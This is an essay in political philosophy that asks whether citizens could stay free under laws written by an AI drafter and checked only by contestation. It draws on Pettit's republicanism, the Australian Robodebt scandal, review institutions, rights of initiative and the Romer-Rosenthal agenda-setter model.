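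Estlund shows that the passport example, as it stands, does not apply to the state, because a tiny share in control is not control. Pettit can reply that nobody who accepts others as equals may ask for more than an equal share. But freedom must require more than an equal share. Nora would hardly be free if ten million Norwegians, including her, voted on whether she could leave the house. Pettit's theory avoids this result because it also requires the state to establish basic liberties, such as freedom of movement, and to entrench them against its own interference. Estlund mentions that one could instead admit that the collective has arbitrary power over each of us and argue that our equal shares help to justify it. This may be more candid, but it gives up Pettit's claim that citizens can be free of such power.

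The philosopher Thomas Simpson raised a different objection in 2017. He argues that the people are not an organised agent like a company, so republicans must say that the people control officials because they could act together if necessary. But the strangers in a restaurant could also act together to keep you out. Republicans cannot dismiss this possibility as very unlikely, because they hold that a husband's power over his wife matters even if he will never use it. Simpson concludes that either the people cannot control officials, or countless groups dominate everybody and republican freedom is impossible.

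Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, answer that the mere possibility of coordinating is not an ability. In their two-person model, A can frustrate something B wants to do at a cost, *c*, and will intervene when *v*, the value A places on stopping B, is greater than *c*. A is able to frustrate B's choice if B would give way when A intervened and A would intervene if *v* were high enough. A single person will nearly always meet the second condition, but a group may not, because each member can care a great deal and still do nothing while waiting for the others. The strangers in the restaurant would probably fail in this way, but the citizens of a well-ordered republic can overcome the problem well enough to control at least some officials.

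This answers Simpson's dilemma, since under a single standard the people can qualify as able to act while most chance collections of strangers do not. But the same standard makes it harder to claim that the people have control. A right of veto gives citizens control only if enough of them would sign and vote when they cared about a measure, and writing the right into a constitution can't ensure that they would.

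Ingham and Lovett also have to say when a person's ability to interfere is so well constrained that the person no longer dominates anyone. If person A would get a long prison sentence for holding you captive, only a deranged A would do it, and they think it reasonable to ignore that possibility. But a republican can't ignore a possibility just because it is unlikely, so whether A dominates you depends largely on which possibilities can be ignored. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, judges that republican freedom might be possible but that its requirement of protection is too vague for us to be sure.

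Niko Kolodny argues in a 2023 book that a people strong enough to check the state would itself be unchecked. If it wanted to harm someone, it could stop checking the state and let the state harm that person. Pettit replies that the people are more like drivers than like a company. Drivers jointly prevent collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no plan for jointly attacking cyclists. Similarly, citizens have plans for electing and challenging a government, but it doesn't follow that they have a plan for ceasing to check it.

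Pettit's reply works against the idea that the people are a tyrant who can do anything. It works less well for a popular veto, which gives a majority a ready-made plan to use against a minority. Even if drivers may have no plan for attacking cyclists, a veto gives voters one for cancelling the cycle lanes. A check can also fail without any plan. If a small group needs 50,000 signatures to stop a measure and nobody else is interested, the measure stands although no one has conspired against the group. Both cases are reasons to let individuals challenge a measure without majority support and to protect basic liberties from the veto.

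Kolodny would replace the ideal of freedom from domination. He thinks people mainly have a claim against ranking below another person. On his account, officials do not rank above you if, among other things, they serve impersonal reasons, live under their own rules and answer to citizens who have equal opportunities for influence. Pettit points out that, on this account, it would probably be enough for officials to observe these conditions voluntarily. Someone who thinks Nora has a complaint against even the kindest husband will want the conditions enforced.

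### A checklist for the model regime

Applied to the model regime, these arguments give ten requirements. The failing cases are invented.

| Requirement | What the regime needs | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Anyone affected can start a challenge on the same terms | A hearing costs a month's wages, so landlords challenge rent rules and tenants don't |
| Independence | Powers of challenge that do not depend on the operator's goodwill | After losing a vote, the operator doubles the number of signatures needed for the next one |
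| Effect | Successful challenges change what the government does | A tribunal strikes down a fee, and the operator brings it back under another name |
| Acceptable direction | Challenges together keep policy within terms people accept | Voters block a few measures at random, and policy as a whole still goes where the operator wants |
| Basis | The published reasons are the ones that drove the decision | The operator decides to close a clinic and then has the drafter write a justification |
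| Voice | People hear of a measure in time and have a usable way to object | A new benefit leaves out foster carers, who learn of it after the deadline |
| Forum | An impartial body hears each objection and answers it | The drafter rules on complaints about its own proposals |
| Protected liberties | Neither the operator nor a majority can single people out or remove basic liberties | Voters strike down the only rule that lets a small religious group hold its services |
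| Capacity to act together | Enough citizens would sign and vote if they cared enough | Millions oppose a measure, but the law forbids anyone to organise a petition |
| Tough luck | Losers have good reason to think the result did not depend on hostility or indifference to them | The operator chooses among three equal prison sites by picking the district it dislikes |

Legitimacy comes in degrees, so one failure doesn't make the whole regime illegitimate. Pettit tolerates breaches that are isolated and, ideally, open to remedy. If the foster carers can get the benefit rule reopened, the regime has made a mistake, but it dominates people who don't complain if its rules routinely leave them out.

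Independence matters more than the other items because an operator that can rewrite the rules of challenge can take away the rest. Pettit suggests in his 2025 handout that changes to the constitution should ideally need a supermajority drawn from conflicting parts of society, so that no one group can capture it. In the model regime, such a rule would have to cover the number of signatures, the length of the consultation and the appointment of the review bodies. It would also make bad rules harder to repair, including any that the operator had written into the original design.

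## What can courts, ombudsmen and review bodies do with a challenge?

The model regime depends on review bodies that can hear a challenge and do something about it. Democracies already have several kinds, with very different powers. Details vary by country, but the usual arrangement is roughly this:

| Channel | Who can start a case? | What must they show? | Does the measure stop meanwhile? | What can they win? | Does it bind the government? |
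|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional court | In Germany, people who claim a breach of their own basic rights; in France, before a bill becomes law, senior office-holders or 60 members of either chamber | The law conflicts with the constitution | Seldom, unless the court orders it; a French referral does hold up the bill | The law, or part of it, falls | Yes, for everyone |
| Judicial review | Someone the decision affects | The agency exceeded its powers, or acted unfairly or irrationally | Only if the court orders it | The court cancels the decision and usually sends it back | Yes, but the agency may reach the same result lawfully |
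| Appeal tribunal | The person whose case it is | A different decision would be better | Usually only if the tribunal or agency agrees | A new decision replaces the old one | Yes, in that case |
| Ombudsman | Anyone with a complaint about an agency; many ombudsmen can also start an inquiry themselves | Bad administration, such as delay or misleading advice | No | A report with recommendations | No |
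| Auditor | The auditor, who chooses what to examine | Waste, weak controls or poor results | No | A report, usually to parliament | Usually not |

### Legality and merits

In judicial review, a court normally considers only whether an agency's decision was lawful, while an appeal tribunal also considers its merits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), a report on how Australia's federal agencies respond to appeals, explains that a tribunal "stands in the shoes" of the official and decides the case afresh, using new evidence if there is any. The tribunal must reach the correct decision where the law allows only one, and the preferable decision where the law allows several.

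Suppose an agency refuses to buy a disabled man a powered wheelchair. A court could cancel the refusal if the official had ignored part of the statute, but the agency would then decide again. A tribunal could read a new report from his physiotherapist and grant him the wheelchair. But if the statute itself caps spending below the price of a decent wheelchair, the tribunal has to apply the cap, because it can review the merits of the decision but not those of the law behind it.

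This leaves a large gap for someone who thinks a lawful policy is unwise. Suppose an AI drafter replaces rural buses with taxi vouchers. The measure breaches nobody's rights, the operator has consulted properly, and the agency hands out the vouchers correctly. A villager who expects the taxis never to come has no case in court, and a tribunal can only check that she received the right number of vouchers. An ombudsman may report that the scheme treats people badly, and an auditor may find that it costs more than the buses did, but the operator doesn't have to act on either finding. The villager would have to rely on the consultation, protest or the popular veto. Review bodies don't supply missing policies either, though a constitutional ruling occasionally orders a legislature to act.

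Binding decisions can also come too late. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that between July 2023 and May 2024, the median Australian tribunal case took 16 weeks if it concerned the welfare agency and 127 weeks if it concerned the Department of Home Affairs, which handles visas and citizenship. There were 59,949 Home Affairs cases waiting, nearly three times as many as the tribunal had finished in those eleven months. France's Constitutional Council must rule on a bill within one month, or eight days if the government declares it urgent. But this review happens before the law takes effect, and many faults appear only in use. If an AI drafter produced measures faster than governments do now, the queues would grow unless the review bodies grew too.

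### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt was an Australian scheme, launched in 2015, to recover money the government thought it had overpaid in welfare. It used tax data and arithmetic rather than AI, but it shows what can happen when people can appeal against an automated policy one case at a time.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme came about and why nobody stopped it. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, reproduces parts of its findings. The Department of Human Services compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income welfare recipients had declared. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. It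 then counted an overpayment for any fortnight in which this average exceeded what the recipient could earn without losing benefit.

For example, a woman might be out of work and on benefit from July to December, then earn $26,000 between January and June. If her employer reports the sum for the whole financial year, averaging assigns $1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. She appears to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefit, although she earned nothing then and owes nothing.

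Before Robodebt, compliance officers contacted recipients and could demand information from employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes for earnings from five years earlier, and could face an automatic 10% penalty. The first round covered 866,857 possible overpayments. Pilot results implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, but managers focused on completing reviews and saving money.

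### The appeals that changed nothing

People who appealed often won. Bill Shorten, a critic of the scheme's authors and a minister in the government that set up the Royal Commission, recalls in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal began questioning the legal basis for averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful.

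These decisions came from the tribunal's first tier, which sat in private and did not publish them. An appeal by the department to the second tier would have made the cases public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department neither appealed against Carney's decisions nor changed its policy. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carried on averaging. The newspaper reports that 431 tribunal cases went against averaging and 114 accepted it; Shorten puts the first figure at 424.

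Because the tribunal was divided and its ruling in one case did not bind the department in the next, the department had good reason to ask a court for a definitive answer. In a 2021 judgment on the scheme, quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Federal Court held that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or by appealing.

Losing individual appeals also cost the government little. It eventually repaid some 381,000 people, roughly 700 for every tribunal decision on averaging. A department that loses four out of five appeals can still recover far more money than it loses if hardly anyone appeals. In Pettit's terms, the recipients who won had interventional control over their own debts, but their wins gave the department little reason not to send out more debt notices.

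Elizabeth Bundy, who was in charge of the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Reading every tribunal decision would have been difficult, since there were about 13,000 a year. An AI system could easily read them all and report that tribunal members kept making the same objection. But the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had held legal advice against the scheme since 2014, so its officials did not need a better summary of the rulings to know of the problem.

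Asking for a review also did not reliably protect people in the meantime. Under Robodebt, recipients had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began taking money from their benefit, far less than the 16 weeks that a typical welfare appeal took in 2023–24. The law blog barnoldlaw (2022) quotes evidence to an inquiry about a woman with a brain injury whose file recorded that debt recovery should pause during her appeal. She kept getting calls, and the agency eventually explained that "the computer is initiating these calls and they can't be overridden."

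### The inquiry officials misled

An ombudsman can examine a whole scheme, which the tribunal could not do. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry into Robodebt without a formal request. According to BTW Media, the inquiry identified problems with communication, usability, fees and the treatment of vulnerable people. But a department can improve its communication and usability and still pursue people for debts they don't owe.

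The Royal Commission found that the Department of Social Services concealed critical information from the Ombudsman and presented the scheme as lawful. It also found that Human Services staff showed an "alarming readiness" to mislead him. When his office raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, officials replied that the method used the best available evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in 2026, concludes that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary at Social Services, engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the 2017 inquiry. The anti-corruption commission did not refer her for prosecution because her key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

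A review body in the model regime could face the same difficulty, since the operator would hold the drafter's instructions and earlier drafts. A right to request those records would not be enough if the operator could choose which ones to hand over.

### The case that ended it

Averaging stopped in November 2019, after Deanna Amato took her debt to the Federal Court. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says the court found the scheme unlawful. But, as BTW Media notes, the government consented to the court's orders after accepting that averaged tax data could not by itself establish a debt. A year later it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to begin, so it never had to defend averaging at trial. In all, it repaid $746 million and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

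Amato's case was also about one person's debt. But unlike a private tribunal decision, it was public, and a court's view of the statute carried authority for everyone else in her position. Amato's case came 32 months after Carney's first ruling. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission counts 681,292 reviews in a programme that ran from early 2017, so most of the people it targeted became involved after the tribunal began to object.

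Elections did not stop Robodebt either. The governing coalition won two federal elections while the scheme was running. Most voters had never received a debt notice, and those who had were current or recent welfare recipients, a group with little political support. They needed another way to challenge the scheme, but neither the tribunal nor the ombudsman had enough power over it as a whole.

### Repairs

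Many of the proposals in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) address these failures. The report recommends that agencies stop recovering a debt while somebody is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to continue. The tribunal should publish first-tier welfare decisions that settle important points of law, and the department should tell its head about significant ones. Officials should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. Where government automates decisions, it should publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and it should consider giving a permanent body the power to audit them.

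The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman are now in place. However, in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions. This is a reason to also be wary of acceptance rates as a measure of an ombudsman's influence, since a government may accept a recommendation years before acting on it, and may find it easiest to accept the ones that matter least.

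In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on another of the Department of Social Services' methods for recalculating debts, which the Ombudsman had already examined in two reports in 2023. In October the department again chose to follow its own interpretation of the law, but this time it said so publicly, so people could find out that they had an argument against their debts.

Robodebt was an easy case in one respect, because the scheme broke an existing statute. If Parliament had amended the statute to allow averaging, the tribunal would have had to uphold the debts and Amato would probably have lost. In the model regime, the drafter writes measures that take effect as law, so it could authorise averaging from the start. Challengers would then need to rely on a higher standard, such as a constitutional right to have the state decide on evidence about the person concerned, and most constitutions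 have few provisions that specific.

### Who controls the reviewers?

Stronger review bodies would help people like the Robodebt recipients, but they would also give more power to unelected judges and officials. Roussin (2013), in *Démocratie contestataire ou contestation de la démocratie*, makes this objection to Pettit. Courts and expert commissions are supposed to make government serve the common interest, but citizens disagree about what that is. If judges overrule an elected majority, they impose one contested view of it, and those who disagree may have no further appeal. Roussin thinks this risks bringing back the domination that contestation was meant to prevent. She also cites Jeremy Waldron, who argues that democracy always loses something when an unelected body overrides the popular will, even if the decision is excellent.

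Pettit answers that moving power from representatives to judges would be undemocratic only if democracy meant carrying out a collective will. He thinks democracy's purpose is to make government follow public reasons, so an independent body may serve that purpose better than politicians.

Pettit's example is criminal sentencing. In the 1988 US presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis over a horrific crime by a prisoner on furlough from a Massachusetts jail, although the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. Politicians learned never to look soft on crime. Pettit would have parliament appoint a commission, including experts and representatives of the public, to set sentencing guidelines and judge them by their overall results. Parliament would keep final control but stay out of individual decisions.

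Roussin, drawing on Nadia Urbinati, replies that how severely to punish people is a political question, and that experts and judges bring political views to it like everyone else. Pettit does not claim that experts and judges know the common interest better than others do. He also answers, as Roussin reports it, that popular control does not require popular action. Citizens can leave most of the monitoring of government to pressure groups and independent bodies, provided the whole system keeps government on terms they accept. He thinks mass protest is a poor way to hear most complaints, because there are too many complaints and public passion makes hearings unfair. The Robodebt recipients would probably have done badly in a popular debate about welfare cheats.

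Pettit's defence is weaker when an AI writes policy. His reviewers check elected authors and remain under a parliament's ultimate control, whereas here unelected reviewers would check an unelected drafter.

How serious the objection is depends on what reviewers are allowed to decide. A court that can only enforce written limits has less room to impose its own politics than a body that can reject a policy for being unwise. But the villager with the taxi vouchers needs the second kind of body. Roussin would prefer more popular institutions of challenge, and points to the citizens' assemblies of British Columbia and Iceland. For disputes such as where to put a prison or a main road, Pettit recommends deliberative polls, in which around 300 randomly chosen people study and discuss a question before giving their opinions. He uses them to advise government, but a similar panel could have the power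 to send a measure back on its merits, while judges ruled only on its legality. The panel would disband afterwards, so its members could hardly become an entrenched elite, though whoever briefed them would have a lot of influence.

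## Can citizens be free under laws that no elected person wrote?

Pettit would take sentencing and other decisions away from politicians. His reasons apply to so much of government that someone who wanted an AI system to write the law could use most of them.

### Judges in their own cause

In his 2004 paper, Pettit starts from the old legal rule that nobody should judge their own case. Elected politicians break this rule whenever a decision affects their chances of re-election, even if they want to serve the public. They break it most plainly when they draw electoral boundaries. Many countries have given this job to a commission, which must justify its map under strict guidelines that all sides have accepted. Governments leave interest rates to central banks for a similar reason. Pettit would also consider a body to approve large spending projects in marginal constituencies, where a new railway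 station might decide who holds the seat.

Elections can also distort policy less directly, through people's moral ideals. Suppose a country has legal, regulated brothels, and this protects prostitutes from abuse and disease better than a ban would. A politician can still win votes by asking people whether they approve of prostitution. Most don't, and they will probably answer that question instead of considering which arrangement has better consequences. Pettit sees the same pattern in debates about drugs. For such questions he suggests a body at arm's length from parliament, with members from the professions and from different parts of public opinion. It would issue guidelines and monitor the results over many years.

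### A drafter with no seat to defend

Almost any policy can win or lose votes, so the argument for taking electoral boundaries and interest rates out of politicians' hands seems to apply to other policies too. An AI drafter never stands for election, so it has no reason of its own to put a railway station in a marginal seat or to look tough on drugs.

Pettit's later theory seems to leave room for an AI drafter. The ruling committee he imagined in 2019 stops dominating people once outside pressure holds it to public reasons. Pettit writes that elections "would seem to be a good idea" as one source of that pressure, which makes them a means of control. If courts, citizen panels and a popular veto could control a drafter just as well, citizens would have little to complain about. A defender could add that aides and lawyers already write much of the law. A voter's share in authorship is one vote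 among millions every few years, whereas one person's challenge can bring down a measure.

This is a serious argument, but it goes beyond what Pettit says in three places.

His independent bodies each have one job and a written brief, whereas the drafter would write policy on everything. An electoral boundary commission can follow guidelines because people broadly agree on what a fair map requires, but they have no such agreement about how to divide a national budget.

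Parliament also keeps what Pettit calls "hands-off" control over all the bodies he describes, as it would over the sentencing commission. The model regime has no parliament with that kind of control.

Finally, Pettit's 2026 draft still pairs contestation with "selectional" control, meaning the people's control over who serves in government. Elections are central to this control, but not every post requires a vote, since he also counts public or legislative scrutiny of appointments. Citizens who could confirm and dismiss the operator would therefore have some selectional control, but the five steps of the model regime don't give them that power.

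The operator may also want to keep a seat or renew a contract. A drafter with nothing to gain lacks the incentive elections give politicians to look for policies people want, so it will look for them only if someone tells it to.

### Rule by a robot

Pettit came close to discussing such a regime in 2019, when he asked how a state could do its work without subjecting anyone to another's will. He first considered a state with no will at all, whose laws emerged as if from a natural force or an invisible hand. He rejected this because nothing of that kind could enact laws, administer them and judge people who break them. He then considered a state directed by a robot that has no will but does everything citizens might wish.

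He dismisses the robot for two reasons. He thinks that even an ideal one could not keep the law up to date as technology and culture change and as people revise their views of their own interests, including which liberties they want. And if it could, people would still need a way to question and reverse the decision to put it in charge. Otherwise every later generation would be subject to the will of whoever introduced it.

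The worry about keeping laws up to date is now weaker, at least as a point about technology, because a drafter that can revise a measure overnight after losing a case might adapt faster than any parliament. Detecting that people's interests have changed is harder, because citizens can challenge only measures that exist. If workers come to want a legal right to ignore their employer's messages at night, and no measure deals with such messages, they have nothing to challenge. The drafter might find evidence of the demand in surveys or newspapers, but only if its operator has it look there.

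The model regime as described does not address the worry about later generations. Citizens could challenge individual measures for fifty years without ever voting on whether an AI system should still write the law. Holding that vote at fixed intervals, or whenever enough people demanded it, would answer Pettit's point, provided that ending the regime remained practical. The vote would achieve little if, for example, nobody else still knew how to draft a tax code.

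In Pettit's paper, not every agent is capable of domination. A household robot that puts the furniture in order each night is an agent, but to dominate you it would have to understand what a choice is, identify your options and be able to interfere with them as it wished. Whether an AI drafter meets those conditions, or lacks a will of its own as the robot does, is open to argument.

But Pettit also thinks that a state can dominate people even when none of its officials does. A judge may have to impose a sentence she dislikes because she would lose her job if she refused. In a state full of such officials, the law could still "evolve, as under an independent will". So replacing ministers with an AI drafter that has no wishes, under an operator bound by rigid procedures, would not by itself free anyone from domination.

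### The legislative algorithm

Pettit's note on the robot cites a longer treatment of the possibility, Zuehl's Princeton thesis *Collective Self-Determination* (2016), which argues that democracy is valuable partly because it gives people control over the structure of their social world. *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, by Lovett and Zuehl, borrows an example from the thesis. A reliable deity creates an algorithm that turns a description of current social conditions into perfectly just laws, and a country could change its constitution to let this algorithm replace the legislature. Lovett and Zuehl admit that an unjust society would have strong reasons to do so, but they think it would still lose something. In their view, theories like Pettit's cannot explain that loss, because an algorithm cannot coerce anyone and everybody would be equally powerless under it.

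Pettit can reply that people would live under the will of whoever adopted the algorithm. Lovett and Zuehl assume that the dead cannot have that kind of power over the living. If they are right, his reply fails once the people who adopted the algorithm have died. He could still say that the state enforcing the algorithm's laws continues to exist, and that its citizens need some control over it.

Lovett and Zuehl think people would lose joint authorship of their laws. Two people jointly author the colour of their house if each aims for them to paint it blue together, their plans fit together, and each will do their part only if the other does. Citizens can jointly author a policy in the same way, although no single vote decides it. Their intentions have to help bring the policy about in the right way, so approving of it isn't enough. It may not count as authorship if a third party keeps arranging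 the world so that their shared intentions come true. An AI drafter that predicts what people want and supplies it would be much like that third party. Citizens who organised to strike down a measure could be joint authors only of its defeat.

A republican can accept all this and still deny that it shows domination. If you let an architect design your house, you miss the satisfaction of designing it yourself, but the architect doesn't become your master as long as you can reject the plans. Lovett and Zuehl themselves present joint authorship as a good beyond protection from bad relationships. They also say that politically apathetic citizens miss out on it, so many people in existing democracies must have very little of it. Their argument works better against the claim that editing gives people everything worth having in democracy than against the claim that editing can keep them free in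 Pettit's sense.

The other work Pettit cites is a 2018 chapter by the German philosopher Rainer Forst. Its title translates as "The New Republican Machine", and its subtitle calls Kantian republicanism indispensable. The model regime meets one demand of Forst's wider theory better than another. Pettit's *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism* reports Forst's view that justice requires a democratic structure in which each person can seek justification. Published reasons and independent review bodies might go a long way towards providing that. But Normative Orders, a research centre in Frankfurt, says Forst's project also draws on Kant's idea of a republic in which everyone is an equal co-author of the laws, and a right to demand reasons for laws doesn't make citizens their co-authors.

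### The case for elected authors

Several political theorists argue that citizens need a share in writing their laws, for reasons that have little to do with how satisfying it is. In her 2010 article "Unpolitical Democracy", Nadia Urbinati objects that theorists such as Pettit model politics on the courtroom. Judges should be impartial, but citizens are entitled to take sides, organise, try to win, and try again if they lose. If impartial bodies settle more and more questions, citizens can only watch and object. If an AI drafted the budget, a socialist and a libertarian could both challenge it every year, but neither could hope to write it.

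The best reply is that a drafter could write more than one programme, such as a low-tax budget and a high-spending one, each internally consistent, and let citizens choose. But choosing between rival programmes is much of what citizens do in a general election, so anyone who defends the drafter this way gives up the claim that editing is enough.

Richard Bellamy, himself a republican, uses the ideal of non-domination to argue against the power of judges in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007). Like Roussin, he objects to courts imposing a contested view, even on rights, because people disagree about rights as reasonably as they do about taxes. Bellamy thinks equal votes and competing parties protect people better than courts do, because equal votes give each person's opinion the same weight and a party that needs a majority has to listen to many different groups.

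Pettit answers that minorities whom majorities keep outvoting need constitutional protection, as well as equality commissioners and ombudsmen to take up their complaints. An ethnic or religious minority can lose every vote for decades, and party competition won't help if no party needs its support. IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technologies, calls this the "sticky minority" problem in its discussion of his book *Just Freedom*. The problem is a good reason to have judges, but not to do without elected lawmakers, so Bellamy's objection applies more strongly to the model regime than to Pettit. Making the popular veto final on most measures, and court rulings final only on basic liberties, would partly answer the objection, since citizens would then have equal votes on what to refuse.

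In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), John McCormick objects to leaving the editing of laws to courts and commissions. They are full of wealthy, educated people, and he doubts that they will protect anyone else from the wealthy. He proposes an American version of the Roman tribunes, made up of 51 citizens chosen by lot for a year, with the richest tenth of households excluded. They could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision, and call one national referendum.

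According to IEET, Pettit answers the charge of creating a technocratic elite by appealing to "indicative" representatives. They take no instructions from us, but we expect them to act much as we would because they share many of our values. The law setting up a commission can require lay members as well as professionals and give them a clear, limited brief. They should publish regular reports, answer freedom of information requests and sometimes face questions from elected representatives. IEET doubts that appointments would be so clean in practice, and says that party politics sometimes dominates them in Ireland. The model regime would also have no elected representatives to ask the questions.

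A republican could adopt McCormick's tribunes as a review body, since contestatory democracy does not require reviewers to be lawyers. But the tribunes can also call a referendum on a subject of their choice, so McCormick did not rely on vetoes alone.

Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens defer blindly when they must obey other people's decisions without any control over them. She makes this objection to government by experts and to randomly chosen panels with the power to decide. The members of a panel may have excellent reasons for their decision after a week of study, but everyone else has to obey without having been persuaded. Lafont sees no democratic way to avoid changing the minds of the people who must live under the law.

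If people let AI-written measures pass because the drafter is usually right, that could be what Lafont calls blind deference. Republican theorists reply that trust isn't blind if you can check and object. You may trust your accountant with a tax return and still read it, ask about an odd figure and refuse to sign. Lafont partly agrees, since she defends citizens' right to challenge laws in court as a way to make the rest of the public consider the reasons for and against those laws. Her disagreement with Pettit is therefore largely about whether people would actually use their powers to check and object.

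McCormick and Lafont might therefore accept a good deal of editorial control if ordinary people exercised it and took part in the argument. Urbinati and Bellamy want citizens to be able to get their own programme adopted, which they cannot do through editing alone.

### The missing proposal

Suppose that tenants in a city's basement flats are flooded every winter. They want grants for pumps, but each year the drafter proposes higher flood walls along the business district. With enough support, the tenants can veto the walls, but that would leave the offices at risk of flooding too, and even repeated vetoes would not give the tenants the grants they want.

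The idea of joint authorship helps to describe their problem. For Lovett and Zuehl, how far you are the author of a choice depends on having several decent options that you regard as importantly different. Choosing among five hundred almost identical cereals doesn't give you much say over your breakfast. Likewise, a drafter could publish twenty designs for the flood walls, consult on all of them and still offer the tenants nothing they want.

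Whether the tenants are dominated is less clear. In his 2026 draft, Pettit lists agenda-setting among the ways to remove an option from a choice, which would make it interference. But he counts something as interference only if an agent does it knowingly. If the drafter never thinks of pumps, nobody has interfered with the tenants. An operator who tells the drafter to leave pumps out may have interfered, but the tenants can't tell the two cases apart.

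Domination requires only the power to interfere, so the tenants are arguably dominated in both cases, because the operator could have kept pumps out at will. A defender of the regime might answer that nobody can remove an option the tenants never had, and that they are like customers of a shop that doesn't stock pumps. But customers can go to another shop, while the tenants live under a single lawmaker, so it seems more reasonable to treat control over the list of options as part of the state's power over them.

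Pettit's earlier account supports this. In it, a ruling committee decides which options to consider, how to choose among them, and which one to adopt. The committee stops dominating people only when outside pressure constrains all three decisions. A popular veto applies directly only to the last. It may also influence which options the operator considers if the operator fears losing votes, but a group as small as the tenants rarely has enough support to cause that fear.

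### Would a right of initiative solve it?

The obvious remedy is to let citizens make proposals themselves. This right can take several forms:

| Right | What citizens can do | How the pumps could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | Ask for a proposal and get an answer | The operator says no and gives its reasons |
| Right to a draft | Make the drafter write up their idea and publish it | Nobody has to put the draft to a decision |
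| Initiative with a counterproposal | Put their own text to a vote, beside an alternative from the operator | The operator offers cheap flood warnings, and voters settle for those |
| Direct initiative | Put their own text to a vote by themselves | Too few people sign, or most voters don't care about basements |

The European Citizens' Initiative is essentially a petition. A million signatures from at least seven countries require the European Commission to consider making a proposal, but it can decline. A direct initiative is much stronger, because the operator cannot keep a subject off the ballot. It might also work without a vote, because an operator that expects the tenants to succeed may have the drafter propose grants for pumps first, to keep some control over the details.

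Even a direct initiative helps only people who have noticed that a policy is missing. The tenants know that their flats flood, but they may not know that another city solved the problem with a cheap change to its building code. If basement tenants are 2% of the population and an initiative needs signatures from 5%, they must also persuade people with dry homes to sign, and then win a majority at the vote. Minorities that elections tend to neglect would face much the same difficulty with initiatives.

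Frequent initiatives would revive Pettit's objection to government by popular vote, since the city's voters might approve the grants and then reject the money for them. He also doubts that people would vote carefully if they had to do it constantly. In the IEET essay's example, citizens swipe left or right on their phones for every public decision, and Pettit expects them to treat this as a chore and stop informing themselves. The law could require every initiative to include a funding plan. But somebody would have to judge whether the plan covered the cost, and if that were the operator, it could use technical objections to reject initiatives it disliked.

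AI could make it easier for citizens to draft bills. Writing a workable bill used to require lawyers whom few tenants' groups could afford, but such a group could now ask a rival AI system for a first draft. A country using AI to write policy need not give one operator a monopoly on writing proposals. If ten thousand groups submitted bills, however, the ballot couldn't fit them all, and whoever chose among them would set the agenda. A panel of citizens chosen by lot could make that choice, and might pick the pumps even though few people had signed for them.

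A right of initiative that worked well would solve most of the problem, but only by making citizens authors again, so anyone who claims that editing is enough can't rely on this solution. Pettit can, because he never made that claim and suggests citizen-initiated referendums himself. The result would be a mixed regime in which an unelected drafter wrote most of the law and citizens occasionally wrote some of it. Their freedom would still depend heavily on how much the operator could put into the other measures without citizens stopping it.

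## How much power does the drafter keep when citizens can only refuse?

An agenda-setter who needs majority approval can pass a policy that most voters dislike if rejecting it would leave them with something just as bad. Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) shows how this happens when officials propose a budget and residents can only vote yes or no.

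When two candidates compete for a majority, each moves towards the position of the median voter, who has equal numbers of people on either side. A single proposer has no rival, so the median voter can hold out for a better offer and never get one.

### The model

Suppose a city can fund its buses at any level from 0 to 100. The median voter wants level m. The drafter aims for s, whether that goal is its own or its operator's. If citizens refuse the proposal, funding stays at the reversion point, q.

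Suppose q < m < s, so the median voter wants more buses than the city has now and the drafter wants more still. Assume that people mind overshooting as much as falling short, and vote yes if they are indifferent. Refusal leaves the median voter m − q below her ideal, so she will accept anything up to m − q above it, which is 2m − q. Everyone who wants more buses than she does will accept it too, so the proposal passes. The drafter therefore proposes the smaller of s and 2m − q.

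With m = 50 and s = 90, the results are:

| Reversion point (q) | Highest level that passes | Drafter proposes | Median voter's distance from her ideal, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 90 | 45, then 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 30, then 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 10, then 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0, then 0 |

At q = 20, the median voter exchanges a service 30 points too small for one 30 points too large. She is no better off than under the status quo, and she would have preferred any level in between. People who wanted less than 50 are worse off than before, even though the vote was fair and nobody misled them about the proposal.

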